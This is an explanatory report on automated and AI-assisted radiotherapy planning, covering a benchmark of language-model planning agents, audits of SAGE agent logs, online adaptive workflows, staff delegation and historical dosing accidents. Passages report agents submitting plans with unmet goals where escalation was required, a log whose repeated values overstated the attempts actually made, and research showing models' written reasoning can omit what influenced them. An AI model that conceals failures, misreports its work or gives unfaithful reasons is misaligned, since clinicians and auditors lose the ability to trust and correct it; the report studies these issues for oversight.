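- **Stated contradiction:** 99% of the target must receive at least 78 or 78.5 Gy, but no part of the body may exceed 77 Gy. The system should escalate.
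- **Overlap contradiction:** the target and the lower jaw share too much tissue for both of their goals to be met, as the voxel count described earlier proves. The system should escalate.
- **Difficult but possible request:** the spinal cord limit is tight, but a stored plan meets every mandatory goal. The system should submit a plan.

The test compared four systems. The first was a rule-based planning script. The second ran hand-written arithmetic checks for missing structures and both kinds of contradiction before starting the script. In the third, a language model reviewed the request once and either escalated it or passed it to the script. The fourth was a full agent, with a language model making every planning decision. Each system could run up to three optimisations per task, and the two with a language model attempted every task twice.

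With GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model, the systems made the right decision in these shares of attempts:

| Task | Patients | Script | Arithmetic checks, then script | Model review, then script | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stated contradiction | 29 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Overlap contradiction | 10 | 0% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Difficult but possible | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
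| Overall decision accuracy | 30 | 60.0% | 99.2% | 95.4% | 92.1% |

The overall score averages each patient's task scores, then averages the results across patients. Only ten patients had an overlap contradiction, so that task contributes about 9% of the score, while the two tasks that every system passed contribute 60%. If the four tasks counted equally, the model review would score 87.5% and the full agent 80.4%.

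The overlap results are imprecise because they come from only ten patients. The 95% confidence intervals are 25% to 75% for the model review and 10% to 40% for the full agent. Both systems also missed a clear contradiction in one of two attempts, submitting a plan instead of escalating. In that patient, the target and jaw shared 637 voxels, while the two goals together tolerated only 87 failures. During development, the model review had escalated all 25 attempts at overlap contradictions in five other patients, so those results predicted its performance on the new cases poorly.

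The language model had the necessary numbers in its case summary but had to combine them. In each of its 15 misses, the full agent used all three optimisations and then submitted a plan with a list of unmet goals. Its instructions required this unless it had demonstrated that the goals were incompatible. Clearer instructions might therefore help, though the agent would still have to do the arithmetic.

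Language models seem better at catching obvious conflicts. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) tested a model on ten impossible booking requests, such as scheduling more new patients than there were free slots. The prompt contained the scheduling rules and instructions for handling conflicts, and the model caught all ten.

OpenGray's arithmetic checks caught nine of the ten overlap contradictions. They missed the tenth, which exceeded the allowance by two voxels, because they leave a small margin for rounding. Such checks find only the conflicts their developers anticipated, and neither scripted system could read the physicians' notes. The two systems with a language model handled the conflicting notes correctly in 119 of 120 attempts. None of the four systems combined arithmetic checks with a model that reads the notes, which is the obvious next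 step.

The benchmark also lacks requests with tight jaw limits that can barely be met. A system that escalated every request with an unusually low jaw limit would have scored full marks on the overlap task without doing any arithmetic.

A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers might prefer a smaller model. Ministral 3 8B, running on a desktop computer, scored only 31.7% in the review role and 43.5% as a full agent, partly because the software could not use many of its replies. In the review role, it correctly escalated six of 20 attempts at overlap contradictions, but without identifying the problem, since none of the six explanations mentioned the jaw.

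### Why a correct decision could come with a poor plan

All four systems submitted a plan for every difficult but possible request, and OpenGray counted each submission as correct regardless of its dose. Yet 24% of these plans missed at least one mandatory goal that the stored plan had met. In the worst case, the full agent's plan had a D99% of 56.8 Gy in the main target, against a goal of 66.5 Gy. If OpenGray had also required the plan to meet every mandatory goal, each system's overall score would have been 6.4 points lower.

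The script's failures came from its choice of objectives. Nusrat and Thind had found the stored plans with a simple recipe that gave mandatory goals 1,000 times the priority of the others. The script started every priority at 1 and doubled the priority of a missed target goal after each search, so that priority had reached only 4 by the third and last search. This probably explains much of the shortfall. The comparison slightly favours the recipe, because the benchmark excluded two patients for whom the recipe had found no plan.

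The full agent, which chose its own objectives, failed just as often. On routine cases it met every mandatory goal in 47 of 60 attempts (78%), compared with 21 of 30 (70%) for the script. But its plans were nearly three times as complex by the benchmark's measure, so some of that advantage might disappear on a real treatment machine.

The deficient plans and the full agent's plans for the overlap contradictions all came with lists of their unmet goals. An oncologist could not tell from such a list whether to relax a goal or send the plan back for more work.

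### Four SAGE runs that could not finish

Agents in use at a hospital are hard to rerun on a benchmark, but their planning logs record how past runs went. Nusrat and Thind examined 39 SAGE runs from July to September 2026. The 31 patients were prescribed 21 Gy in one fraction, so they were not the patients in the 2025 study. Each plan had five goals: to give more than 95% of the target the full 21 Gy, and to stay below limits for the target's maximum dose, the brainstem, the optic chiasm (where the optic nerves cross) and the surrounding brain.

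In one patient's successful run, only 22% of the target received 21 Gy after the first optimisation. Over the next three rounds, the agent lowered the priority of the objective that capped the target dose from 100 to 35, and eased the objectives for the tissue around the target. Coverage rose to 61%, 88% and then 97%, while the maximum dose rose from 22.2 to 25.7 Gy, still under the limit of 26.5 Gy. Unlike an ordinary approved plan file, the log of this run includes the rejected attempts and their doses.

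SAGE met every goal in 35 of the 39 runs, and in 28 of these it needed only one dose calculation. The other four runs used all ten attempts, and each had one goal it never met. These four runs came from two patients. For Patient 27, the first run gave 12 Gy or more to about 12 cubic centimetres of normal brain, above the limit of 10. The second run met that limit but covered at most 82% of the target. The two goals may have been incompatible, but the logs are not enough to tell. For Patient 30, the target's maximum dose stayed too high in both runs.

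SAGE correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, an easy test because each prompt listed the current values and the goals. But it had no command for stopping or asking for review, so it could only try again. A run that kept failing to meet its goals would matter most in daily replanning, when the patient is waiting on the treatment table.

Under the instructions for Patient 30's second run, the model was supposed to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, and the model never wrote the phrase. SAGE showed the model only the three most recent attempts and never the attempt number. In its reasoning at attempt 7, the model counted those three and concluded that it was too early to write the phrase. A better design would have the software count the attempts and stop the run.

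In Patient 27's first run, a technical failure cut the search short. At attempt 9, the model abbreviated its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis. The software could not read the reply and, after a retry, sent Eclipse only the first objective, an upper limit on the dose to the optic chiasm. The optimiser could not run without an objective requiring dose in the target, so attempts 9 and 10 produced no dose. SAGE repeated the values from attempt 8 both times, so anyone who read only the final values would have assumed ten real attempts instead of eight.

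### What an auditor can rely on

A SAGE trace contains both recorded facts and the model's written reasoning. The recorded facts are the goals and doses in each prompt, the objectives the model proposed, the objectives that reached Eclipse and the resulting dose. An auditor can compare these facts with one another, as Nusrat and Thind did. They found that 84 of 85 sets of objectives matched the model's final proposal, and the exception was the abbreviated list. However, SAGE's model chooses its words partly at random, without a fixed seed, so the same prompt may produce different objectives the next time.

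Written reasoning is harder to verify because a model can give a sensible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers test for this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. When the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. If a stray remark in a patient's notes influenced a planning agent in the same way, the agent's written reasoning might not mention it.

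Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the model's stated reasoning steps one at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. In a similar test of six models, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. These low figures do not prove that the stated reasons were false, because if three findings all point to the same diagnosis, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. This would also help explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%).

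Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a more sensitive method than SAGE's counts of deliberation. They stopped small models at each step of a mathematics solution and let them continue 50 times from that point, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. In one solution, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and checked for an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. A phrase search would have counted both as self-correction. Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than chance, but far from reliably.

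Researchers could test SAGE the same way, by restarting the model just before and just after a statement about a trade-off and comparing the objectives it proposes. Neither SAGE paper reports such a test, so it is unclear how many of the model's 609 trade-off statements affected a plan. The results could be better than on exam questions, because Du and colleagues found that solutions to harder problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, and planning a difficult case takes several rounds of calculation.

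*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot rule it out. Patient 30's log is consistent with this. The model's text at attempt 7 suggested why the warning never appeared. This lead was useful because the auditors could check it against the recorded prompts, which confirmed that the attempt number was missing.

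Researchers can also trace an agent's decisions without relying on written reasons. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025), in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*, studied prostate planning agents that are not language models and write no explanations. They calculated how much each part of the dose-volume histogram raised or lowered the probability of each adjustment. They compared the organs that had influenced each decision with the organs whose excess dose that decision reduced. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agents scored between 0.25 and 0.5. Those with closer matches needed 12 or 13 adjustments per plan instead of about 22. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had tested a language model's internal workings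 in a comparable way.

Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, describe a plan-evaluation tool in which ordinary software checks the doses against the protocol and the language model only writes the summary. In tests, the summaries always agreed with the software's results. An oncologist can check every number in such a summary, but it does not include the reasons a planner or an agent preferred one plan to another.

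## Approval during daily adaptive treatment

In ordinary planning, physicians and physicists can have days to review a plan before the first fraction. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff make a new plan at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table, and they have to approve it within minutes.

Clinics adapt plans daily because organs move and some tumours shrink between sessions. A plan fitted to the day's anatomy may allow a narrower margin around the target.

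### One session, step by step

Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, analysed 613 adaptive sessions of 34 men with prostate cancer at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The hospital uses Ethos, a Varian treatment machine with its own planning software. The machine first takes a cone-beam CT scan with the patient already in position. The software outlines the bladder, rectum and other nearby organs, and a therapist corrects the outlines. The software then uses them to find the current position of the targets, and an oncologist reviews the result.

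Ethos then offers two plans. The scheduled plan is the original, with its dose recalculated on the day's anatomy. The adapted plan is optimised afresh under the same ranked goals, as *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* explains. After staff choose a plan, a second program recalculates the dose and a second scan shows whether anything has moved. In Berlin, an oncologist and a physicist approve the plan before treatment starts.

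The median session took 24 minutes. Reviewing the organs took 3 minutes, reviewing the targets another 3, and calculating and choosing the plan 6. The second scan, the dose check and the treatment together took 6 more. Heidelberg's oncologists took 37 minutes for the comparable contour work, although they did not start from a target that a colleague had already approved.

| Check | Ordinary planning | Daily adaptation |
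|---|---|---|
| Dose goals and margins | Oncologist sets them before planning | Software reuses those of the original plan |
| Contours | Oncologist draws the target and reviews the organs | Therapist, physicist or oncologist corrects drafts in a few minutes |
| Plan | Oncologist can ask for revisions | Oncologist or a delegate picks one of two finished plans |
| Second dose calculation | Physicist checks the result | A program runs it automatically |
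| Test delivery to a detector | Possible before the first session | Not possible while the patient waits |
| Full review of contours and plan | Before the first session | Partly after the session |

A slower review also gives the target region more time to change. In Berlin, each extra minute between the two scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the target region by about 1.1. Five more minutes of careful contouring would therefore raise those odds by roughly 60%.

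The original plan matters more than in ordinary treatment because its margins and optimisation settings shape every later plan. Lin and Kavanaugh, in *Physicists should perform reference planning for CBCT guided online adaptive radiotherapy*, argue that clinics can therefore no longer treat planning and delivery as separate stages with separate checks. In the treatment described in *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, for example, software adds the margin at every session and nobody adjusts it. This avoids daily typing errors, but a margin entered wrongly at the start would be repeated at every session.

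Each session also needs its own record. A template from ASTRO, the American radiation oncology society, has fields for the reason for adapting, the contours edited, the plan used, the result of the dose check, and the covering physician and physicist. The covering physician is often not the one who prescribed the treatment, and so may not know the reasons for the compromises in the original plan.

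### The original plan or the new one

Polce, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*, give the figures for one lung cancer session at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The patient was receiving 15 fractions, and these are the near-maximum doses for that day:

| Organ | Daily limit | Original plan | Adapted plan |
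|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 3.42 Gy | 3.82 Gy | 3.30 Gy |
| Main airways | 3.69 Gy | 4.16 Gy | 3.59 Gy |
| Heart | 4.20 Gy | 3.76 Gy | 3.97 Gy |
| Great vessels | 4.20 Gy | 3.66 Gy | 3.88 Gy |
| Spinal cord | 1.87 Gy | 1.74 Gy | 1.77 Gy |

The original plan broke two limits. Staff chose the adapted plan, which met all five but gave slightly more dose to the heart, vessels and cord. The daily limits are supposed to be the limits for the whole course divided by 15. For the cord that would be 2.33 Gy, not 1.87 Gy. The discrepancy is safe here because the lower limit is stricter, but staff are unlikely to redo the division while a patient is on the table.

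Staff nearly always choose the adapted plan, and in Berlin they used it in 95% of sessions. *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Saarland University Medical Center chose the original plan in only 7 of 1,380 prostate sessions. However, McClatchy, Pursley and colleagues (2026) found a clinically meaningful improvement in at least one dose measure in only 85% of prostate sessions. In the other 15%, the original plan has the advantage of a full physics review, which the adapted plan has not had.

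An adapted plan can be worse than the original. In *Assessing dosimetric benefit from daily online adaptive radiation therapy for esophageal cancer*, Kubiatowicz, Sherer and colleagues (2025) simulated five sessions for each of 19 past patients. Seven benefited clearly, others hardly at all, and some appeared better off with the original plan. The team suspects the optimisation goals were the cause. A goal that is impossible to meet on the day's anatomy may have no effect on the optimisation, and once a hard constraint is met, little prevents a small increase in organ dose. The paper could not include the templates containing these goals because the manufacturer later lost them.

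The comparison between the two plans also depends on the day's contours. An error in them favours the adapted plan, because software has just fitted that plan to the faulty outline, whereas the original plan was fitted to a different one. In Berlin, the main prostate target ranged from 42% smaller to 44% larger than at planning. Swelling and pressure from the rectum can change the prostate's size, but a range this wide probably also reflects differences in how people and software drew the target.

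### What physicians hand over, and when they are called

Regulators clear adaptive systems to assist clinicians, not to plan treatment autonomously. Guberina and colleagues write that qualified clinicians must approve the software's contours, and a physician and a medical physicist must both approve a new plan. Having both at the machine every day is expensive. At Saarland, the therapist calls the physician to the console by radio, and any wait lengthens the session.

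Berlin reduced the physician's work by giving therapists more to correct. When therapists reviewed only the bladder and rectum, oncologists had to correct the targets in 61% of sessions. When therapists also reviewed the prostate, seminal vesicles and usually the bowel, and software built the targets from those outlines, the figure fell to 11%. Much of the work had moved to the therapists, who edited the prostate outline in 82% of the sessions where they reviewed it. Total session time did not change significantly.

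Oncologists looked at every target and found that 11% of sessions needed correction. Kalinauskaite and colleagues conclude that therapists could have handled the other 89% alone, but those sessions were known only after oncologists had checked them all. A therapist working alone would have to recognise the cases that need correction and call for help.

*Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer* (Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues, 2024) reports on 280 sessions in 14 patients at Amsterdam UMC. An oncologist and a physicist attended each patient's first session. Two trained therapists ran the other 266 sessions alone, under a traffic-light protocol that specified when to call for help. They called in 46 of those sessions (17%), mostly about the outline of the small bowel or about an adapted plan whose machine output differed too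 much from the original plan's.

Reviewers sent no comments on 240 of the 280 sessions. This is limited reassurance, because the oncologist routinely checked target coverage only in each patient's first five sessions, 70 in all, and the physicist reviewed a random selection of plans. Oncologists commented on 17 sessions. If all 17 were among those 70, they commented on nearly a quarter of the sessions they routinely checked. In another six sessions, reviewers contacted the therapists to change the procedure immediately.

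The Royal Marsden in London sets different limits. The oncologist contours and approves the first session. A physicist may authorise each later plan, which is judged against dose criteria that oncologists approved in advance (Williams, Mohajer and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring*). This resembles the British rule that lets an operator authorise a standard plan under a clear protocol.

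In Utrecht, therapists must consult the physicist or oncologist on call if the day's plan breaks a goal that the original plan met. They don't have to do so for a goal that the original plan missed, according to Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*. This spares the oncologist from accepting the same compromise every day, though someone still has to notice if the compromise gets much worse. Oncologists review the plans after treatment.

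At Moffitt, physicists lead most sessions and redraw the organ contours, but only a physician may change the target. A physician leads the first session and at least one a week. After every session that a physician did not lead, staff check the contours, plan and images, a stricter rule than Amsterdam's.

Delegating work from oncologists to therapists has not made sessions longer. In Utrecht, where the machine has a built-in MRI scanner, adapting a prostate plan took 28 minutes with oncologists in charge and 25 with therapists. In Amsterdam, the average session fell from 27.6 to 24.1 minutes. Both hospitals also gained experience over that time, which may have contributed to the shorter times. Westerhoff and colleagues cite another clinic where training cut therapists' contouring time from 20 minutes to 8, but the oncologist's compulsory review took up most of the time saved.

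### How closely therapists agree with physicians

The Royal Marsden ran the most useful test of agreement between therapists and oncologists. Therapists first contoured at least ten practice cases, watched an oncologist in five sessions and worked under supervision in five more. An oncologist and a therapist then separately outlined the bladder target on 95 scans from five patients. The median Dice overlap between their outlines was 0.92, and both professions took a median of 6 minutes. Because both started from the same software draft, some of their agreement may be shared error, as in the Essen bladder experiment.

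The team then measured the dose from 46 plans made on therapists' contours against the oncologists' contours. All 46 met the mandatory requirement for the PTV, but only 30 met the optimal one. With no failures in 46 plans, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, and the small number of patients adds to the uncertainty. The margins were also generous, at 5 to 15 mm. The same differences between contours would matter more with the narrow margins that adaptation is meant to allow.

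In Amsterdam, an oncologist scored 84 of the therapists' tumour outlines afterwards. The oncologist agreed with 51, would have moved 22 by less than 3 mm and would have moved 11 by 3 to 6 mm. Goudschaal and colleagues count all 84 as acceptable because the tumour stayed inside the PTV. But the PTV margin is meant to allow for movement, and a contouring error uses up some of it. Varian, which makes the machine, funded the study.

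Harder cases may produce less agreement. In *Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease*, Moreira, Li and colleagues (2025) had five therapists and five oncologists at Princess Margaret in Toronto contour eight patients with a few metastases, allowing 15 minutes per patient. Overlap with the oncologists' consensus averaged 0.82 for therapists and 0.85 for oncologists, but the comparison favoured the oncologists because the consensus came from their own contours. All the therapists reached the pass mark of at least 4 out of 5 in 90% of cases. The hospital had excluded metastases in the liver and pancreas because they vary too much. About 65% of its patients with metastases treated on the MR-guided machine would qualify for therapist-led treatment, and the treating oncologist decides who does.

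### Outcomes in selected patients with selected staff

Agreement on contours does not show whether patients do equally well. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* (Moreira, Rosewall and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 men treated while oncologists led the sessions with 88 treated after therapists took over. In the therapist-led group, an oncologist attended the first session and was to return only if the therapists raised a concern, which they never did.

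Target and organ doses were similar, and about 94% of each group had no sign of recurrence after three years. Moderate or worse urinary side effects during treatment were more common in the therapist-led group (27% against 9%). The most likely reason is that 43% of those men already had such symptoms, compared with 17% in the earlier group. But after adjustment for this and other differences, the association with the change of leader was still close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). All four severe side effects occurred in the therapist-led group. The difference in moderate urinary effects disappeared after treatment. These results make large harms from delegation seem unlikely, but they do not rule out that it contributed to the early symptoms.

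Even a sound result might not apply at another hospital. The Toronto therapists were qualified in both radiotherapy and MRI and had completed a three-phase training programme. Amsterdam's had passed an examination and ten supervised sessions. Both hospitals had first run the machines for a year or more with physicians present. Hospitals also selected their patients. Amsterdam excluded people who could not lie still for 20 minutes without emptying their bladder, Saarland's patients were all fit enough to come in from home, and Moffitt's have to keep their arms overhead for 30 to 45 minutes. The studies did not test whether a clinic could use the same machine and staffing rule without similar training, experience and patient selection.

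### An agent that prepares the day's plan

*One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (Pan, Luca and colleagues, July 2026) describes a planning agent that would take over most of the work between the scan and the review. A clinician first asks whether the original plan is still acceptable. The agent lines up the old scan, contours and dose with the new scan and returns them for inspection. If the clinician decides the anatomy has changed too much, the agent generates an image resembling a planning CT, redraws the contours and predicts a new dose. The whole process takes less than two minutes. The result then goes to the clinical planning system for final review and approval.

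The agent starts with the simplest option and moves to full replanning when the clinician reports a larger change or rejects the first result. The developers call this step escalation, although it involves more computation rather than referral to a person. A clinician who overlooks a change could therefore approve the old plan.

Medical physicists rated the agent's output on past patients from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. They found 93% to 99% of X-ray cases acceptable, depending on the part of the body, and 94% to 96% of proton cases. "Acceptable" included plans that were worse than the one staff had made, and only 48% to 72% of the X-ray cases matched or beat the staff's plan. Unacceptable plans broke at least one limit that the original plan had met.

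No patient has been treated with the agent's plans. The agent predicts a dose, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge does not fully replace optimisation in a planning system. The two minutes therefore exclude some of the work needed before a machine could deliver the dose, and the time a physician needs to check it.

That check would matter most on days when the anatomy had changed most, because the agent then needs generated images for full replanning. Its contours on those images overlapped with the reference by only about 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 when it could reuse the original CT.

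## Accidents, incident reports and the checks built in response

A plan, adapted or not, goes through several checks before the beam is switched on. Investigations of serious accidents show how a dangerous plan can pass all of them, and which further check would have stopped it.

### Panama, 2000–2001

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama City treated patients with a cobalt-60 machine, whose radioactive source emits radiation at a known rate. The dose therefore depends on how long the beam stays on. The hospital's treatment planning system calculated that time. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a physicist traced the outline of each block into the software.

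The software accepted at most four blocks per beam, but an oncologist wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation but still used it in treatment, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found a way to enter all the blocks as a single block, by tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another.

The International Atomic Energy Agency later sent doctors and physicists to investigate, and its *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) gives their account. The software calculated essentially the right treatment time if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but if they ran in the same direction, it underestimated the dose 10 cm deep by half and doubled the treatment time to compensate. A single small block in one corner was enough to cause the error. The software gave no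 warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places either way.

Each of one patient's four beams stayed on for about 1.3 minutes, whereas most beams for similar patients took 0.5 to 0.8 minutes. This patient received 3.8 Gy per session, about twice the hospital's usual prescription, for a total of 61 Gy over 16 sessions. Larger doses per session do more damage per gray, so the investigators equated the total with 83.5 Gy given in ordinary 2 Gy sessions.

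Several people had approved these treatments. The oncologist prescribed the dose and drew the blocks. A physicist entered the data and copied the calculated times into the patient's chart. Another physicist checked that the chart matched the computer's printout and signed, but nobody checked whether the printout itself was correct.

In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review those patients' plans. In this first review, the physicists checked the charts but again assumed that the computer's treatment times were correct, so they found nothing wrong. They did not identify the error until March 2001.

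An outside audit in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, also missed the problem. The auditors tested the software with one shielding block and measured a dose within about 2% of the prescribed one. They did not know about the shortcut because the hospital had no written procedures and nobody had told them about it.

A hand calculation of the treatment time for almost any of these patients would have exposed the error. The difference would often have been close to 100%, compared with the 5% that the American guideline now allows between a plan and its independent dose calculation. The software came with instructions to verify its results independently. A detector on the patient's skin or a colleague who knew the usual treatment times could also have revealed the excess dose. But the hospital treated 70 to 80 patients a day on one machine, often with no oncologist present in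 the evening.

Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, reports that the 28 patients identified as overexposed received up to 105% more than the prescribed dose. By September 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation. Only 11 of the 56 pelvic patients treated with shielding blocks had received a dose within 5% of the prescription. The hospital also followed up 125 patients who had not been overexposed and found more recurrences of cervical cancer than expected, so the investigation may have uncovered a second problem.

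A Panamanian court sentenced two physicists to four years in prison, barred them from practising for seven years, and acquitted a third. The two convicted physicists appealed. The IAEA identified broader causes: an unclear manual, software that accepted improper entries, an untested new method, and a heavy workload.

The manufacturer, Multidata, wrote to its customers that the trouble arose whenever a block's outline crossed itself, and that it was testing a filter to reject such outlines. The US nuclear regulator circulated the letter (NRC, 2001). Multidata also described a line that appears on the screen with improper blocks, but some proper blocks produce the same line, so it was a poor warning. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration obtained an injunction that stopped Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States. The Pan American Health Organization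 began an accreditation programme for cancer centres in Latin America and the Caribbean.

The filter prevents one known mistake. After the accident, FDA and NRC both urged clinics to use independent verification, which can also catch mistakes that programmers haven't anticipated.

### New York, 2005

In March 2005, a man was having radiotherapy for tongue cancer at St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan. After the first few sessions, his oncologist asked for a revised plan to protect his teeth better. The computer crashed while the physicist was saving the revision, and the plan that reached the treatment machine had no instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam, so the leaves stayed wide open. Walt Bogdanich reported the case in the *New York Times* in January 2010.

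The oncologist approved the revised plan that day, and therapists used it to treat the patient in three sessions. The console showed that the leaves were open, but the therapists did not notice. After the third session, the physicist tested the plan and saw the problem. The patient had received several times the intended dose at each session, and he died in 2007.

The test would have prevented the accident if the physicist had run it before the revised plan was first used. A second physicist could also have caught the error by looking at the beam shapes, and a therapist could have caught it at the console. Varian, which made the software, later warned its customers and distributed a new version with a fail-safe.

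The errors in Panama and New York needed different checks. In Panama, staff correctly copied the wrong treatment times from the plan, so comparing the chart with the plan found nothing. In New York, the intended plan was sound, but part of it never reached the machine. Comparing the plan with the machine's settings would have found that error, but recalculating the dose from the intended plan probably would not have.

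### How much several checks catch together

Accidents this serious are rare, but departments record many smaller incidents. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, used 4,407 reports that staff at two academic clinics had filed between 2007 and 2010. None of the incidents had harmed a patient. For the 292 with the greatest potential for harm and 30 minor ones chosen at random, the team judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each incident.

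The estimates mentioned earlier come from this study: physics plan review alone could have detected 63% of the incidents, and a combination of checks 97%. No other single check could have detected half. Seven checks were enough to reach 97%, and adding more did not raise the figure. However, the paper's summary lists eight checks in the best combination, including the therapists' pause before treatment and the weekly chart check.

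These percentages assume that the person doing each check notices everything within its scope. In the mock charts described earlier, physicists caught 67% of the planted errors. If they also caught 67% of the incidents within reach of physics review, the review would detect about 42% of incidents (0.63 × 0.67). This estimate is rough because the two studies used different errors, but the 97% is probably too optimistic for a busy clinic.

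The benefit of a second check depends on which errors it can find. Suppose one check catches 63% of errors and a second catches 50%, and that errors missed by the first are no more likely than others to be missed by the second. The first misses 37 errors in 100. The second catches half of those, leaving 18.5, so together they catch 81.5%.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are in an input that both checks use without verifying, such as the prescription, so neither can find them. To keep their overall rates of 63% and 50%, the checks must catch 78.75% and 62.5% of the other 80 errors. Together they miss about 6 of those 80 as well as the 20, so the combined rate falls from 81.5% to 73.6%. Adding more checks cannot raise the rate above 80% if they all rely on that input. In the worst case, the second check catches only errors that the first has already found, and the combined rate stays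 at 63%.

Clarity PSO describes a case in which neither the oncologist nor the reviewing physician took account of a patient's earlier radiotherapy. The patient was due to receive five fractions of 6 Gy near the area treated before. The earlier treatment was in the oncologist's notes, but the patient had a long medical history and the oncologist forgot about it. The colleague who reviewed the plan was qualified to recognise the danger but did not know about the earlier treatment, and agreed that the plan was appropriate. The oncologist remembered after the first fraction and asked for the doses from both treatments to be added together. The combined doses to the spinal cord and bowel were too high, so the oncologist stopped the treatment.

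In a more successful review from the same collection, one dosimetrist checked another's work and found that nobody had outlined the liver, although the target touched it. While drawing the liver, the reviewer also began to doubt the target, which had been drawn on a single image combining the phases of breathing instead of on each phase separately. The check worked because the reviewer went back to the scan instead of comparing the plan with the existing contours.

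Average detection rates can also undervalue a check that matters for rare errors. Ford and colleagues found that test measurements of intensity-modulated plans before treatment added little to the other checks. Yet this kind of test exposed the open leaves in New York. A clinic that dropped it because of the averages would need another dependable way to confirm that the leaf instructions had reached the treatment machine.

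### Why incident reports do not give error rates

To calculate an error rate, a clinic needs the number of errors and the number of treatments in which they could have occurred. Voluntary reports include only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to report. Suppose one hospital makes 40 errors a year and reports half of them, while another of the same size makes 100 and reports a tenth. The safer hospital files 20 reports and the other files 10, so comparing the number of reports would make the safer hospital look worse.

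A rise in reports can mean that staff have become more careless or more willing to speak up. Errors that nobody notices never appear in the reports, so between August and November 2000, an incident system in Panama would have contained nothing about the doubled treatment times. Staff discover some errors only through a patient's symptoms. In another of Clarity PSO's cases, the top four slices of the oesophagus had no contour, and staff noticed only after a breast cancer patient developed painful inflammation there.

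Incident reports still help explain how errors happen and which checks failed to catch them. They can also help people decide what to automate, as long as nobody treats the number of reports as a measure of risk.

The incidents Ford and colleagues studied date from before today's AI contouring software, so the mix of errors may be different now. If the software draws a target too small and the oncologist approves it, the report may record a contouring error without mentioning the software. Even a department that kept the software's drafts could not calculate an error rate without counting all the AI contours it used.

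Running the same test on every plan in a defined group gives a better estimate of how often errors occur, at least for the errors the test covers. *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool*, published in July 2026, describes such a test, which found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans before physics review. The errors were mostly of low severity. This rate depends heavily on what the software checks. After the developers added a comparison of scheduled and prescribed imaging in October 2024, the share of plans with an error rose from about 25% to 55%. Excluding imaging errors, the rate rose by only about 5%.

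### What rules can and cannot find

Most automated plan checking uses fixed rules. A program compares data from the planning and treatment record systems and lists the differences. In about ten seconds, the July 2026 tool checks more than fifty items, including the patient's identity, dose, fractions, beam angles and gaps in contours.

The team also ran it on 159 plans that physicists had already checked and approved by hand. It found errors in 37.1% of them, which shows that many small discrepancies survived an ordinary review. The most common was a mismatch between the images ordered for positioning the patient and those scheduled. The difference in error rates between this group and the first does not measure the share of errors that physicists had removed, because the two groups contained different plans and the team did not check the written directives in the approved group.

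In 54% of the prescription errors, the plan had gone to the physicist while the prescription was still an unsigned draft. The tool also records when it ran. This matters in clinics whose systems do not lock the plan on export, because a later change to the plan would make the tool's green ticks out of date.

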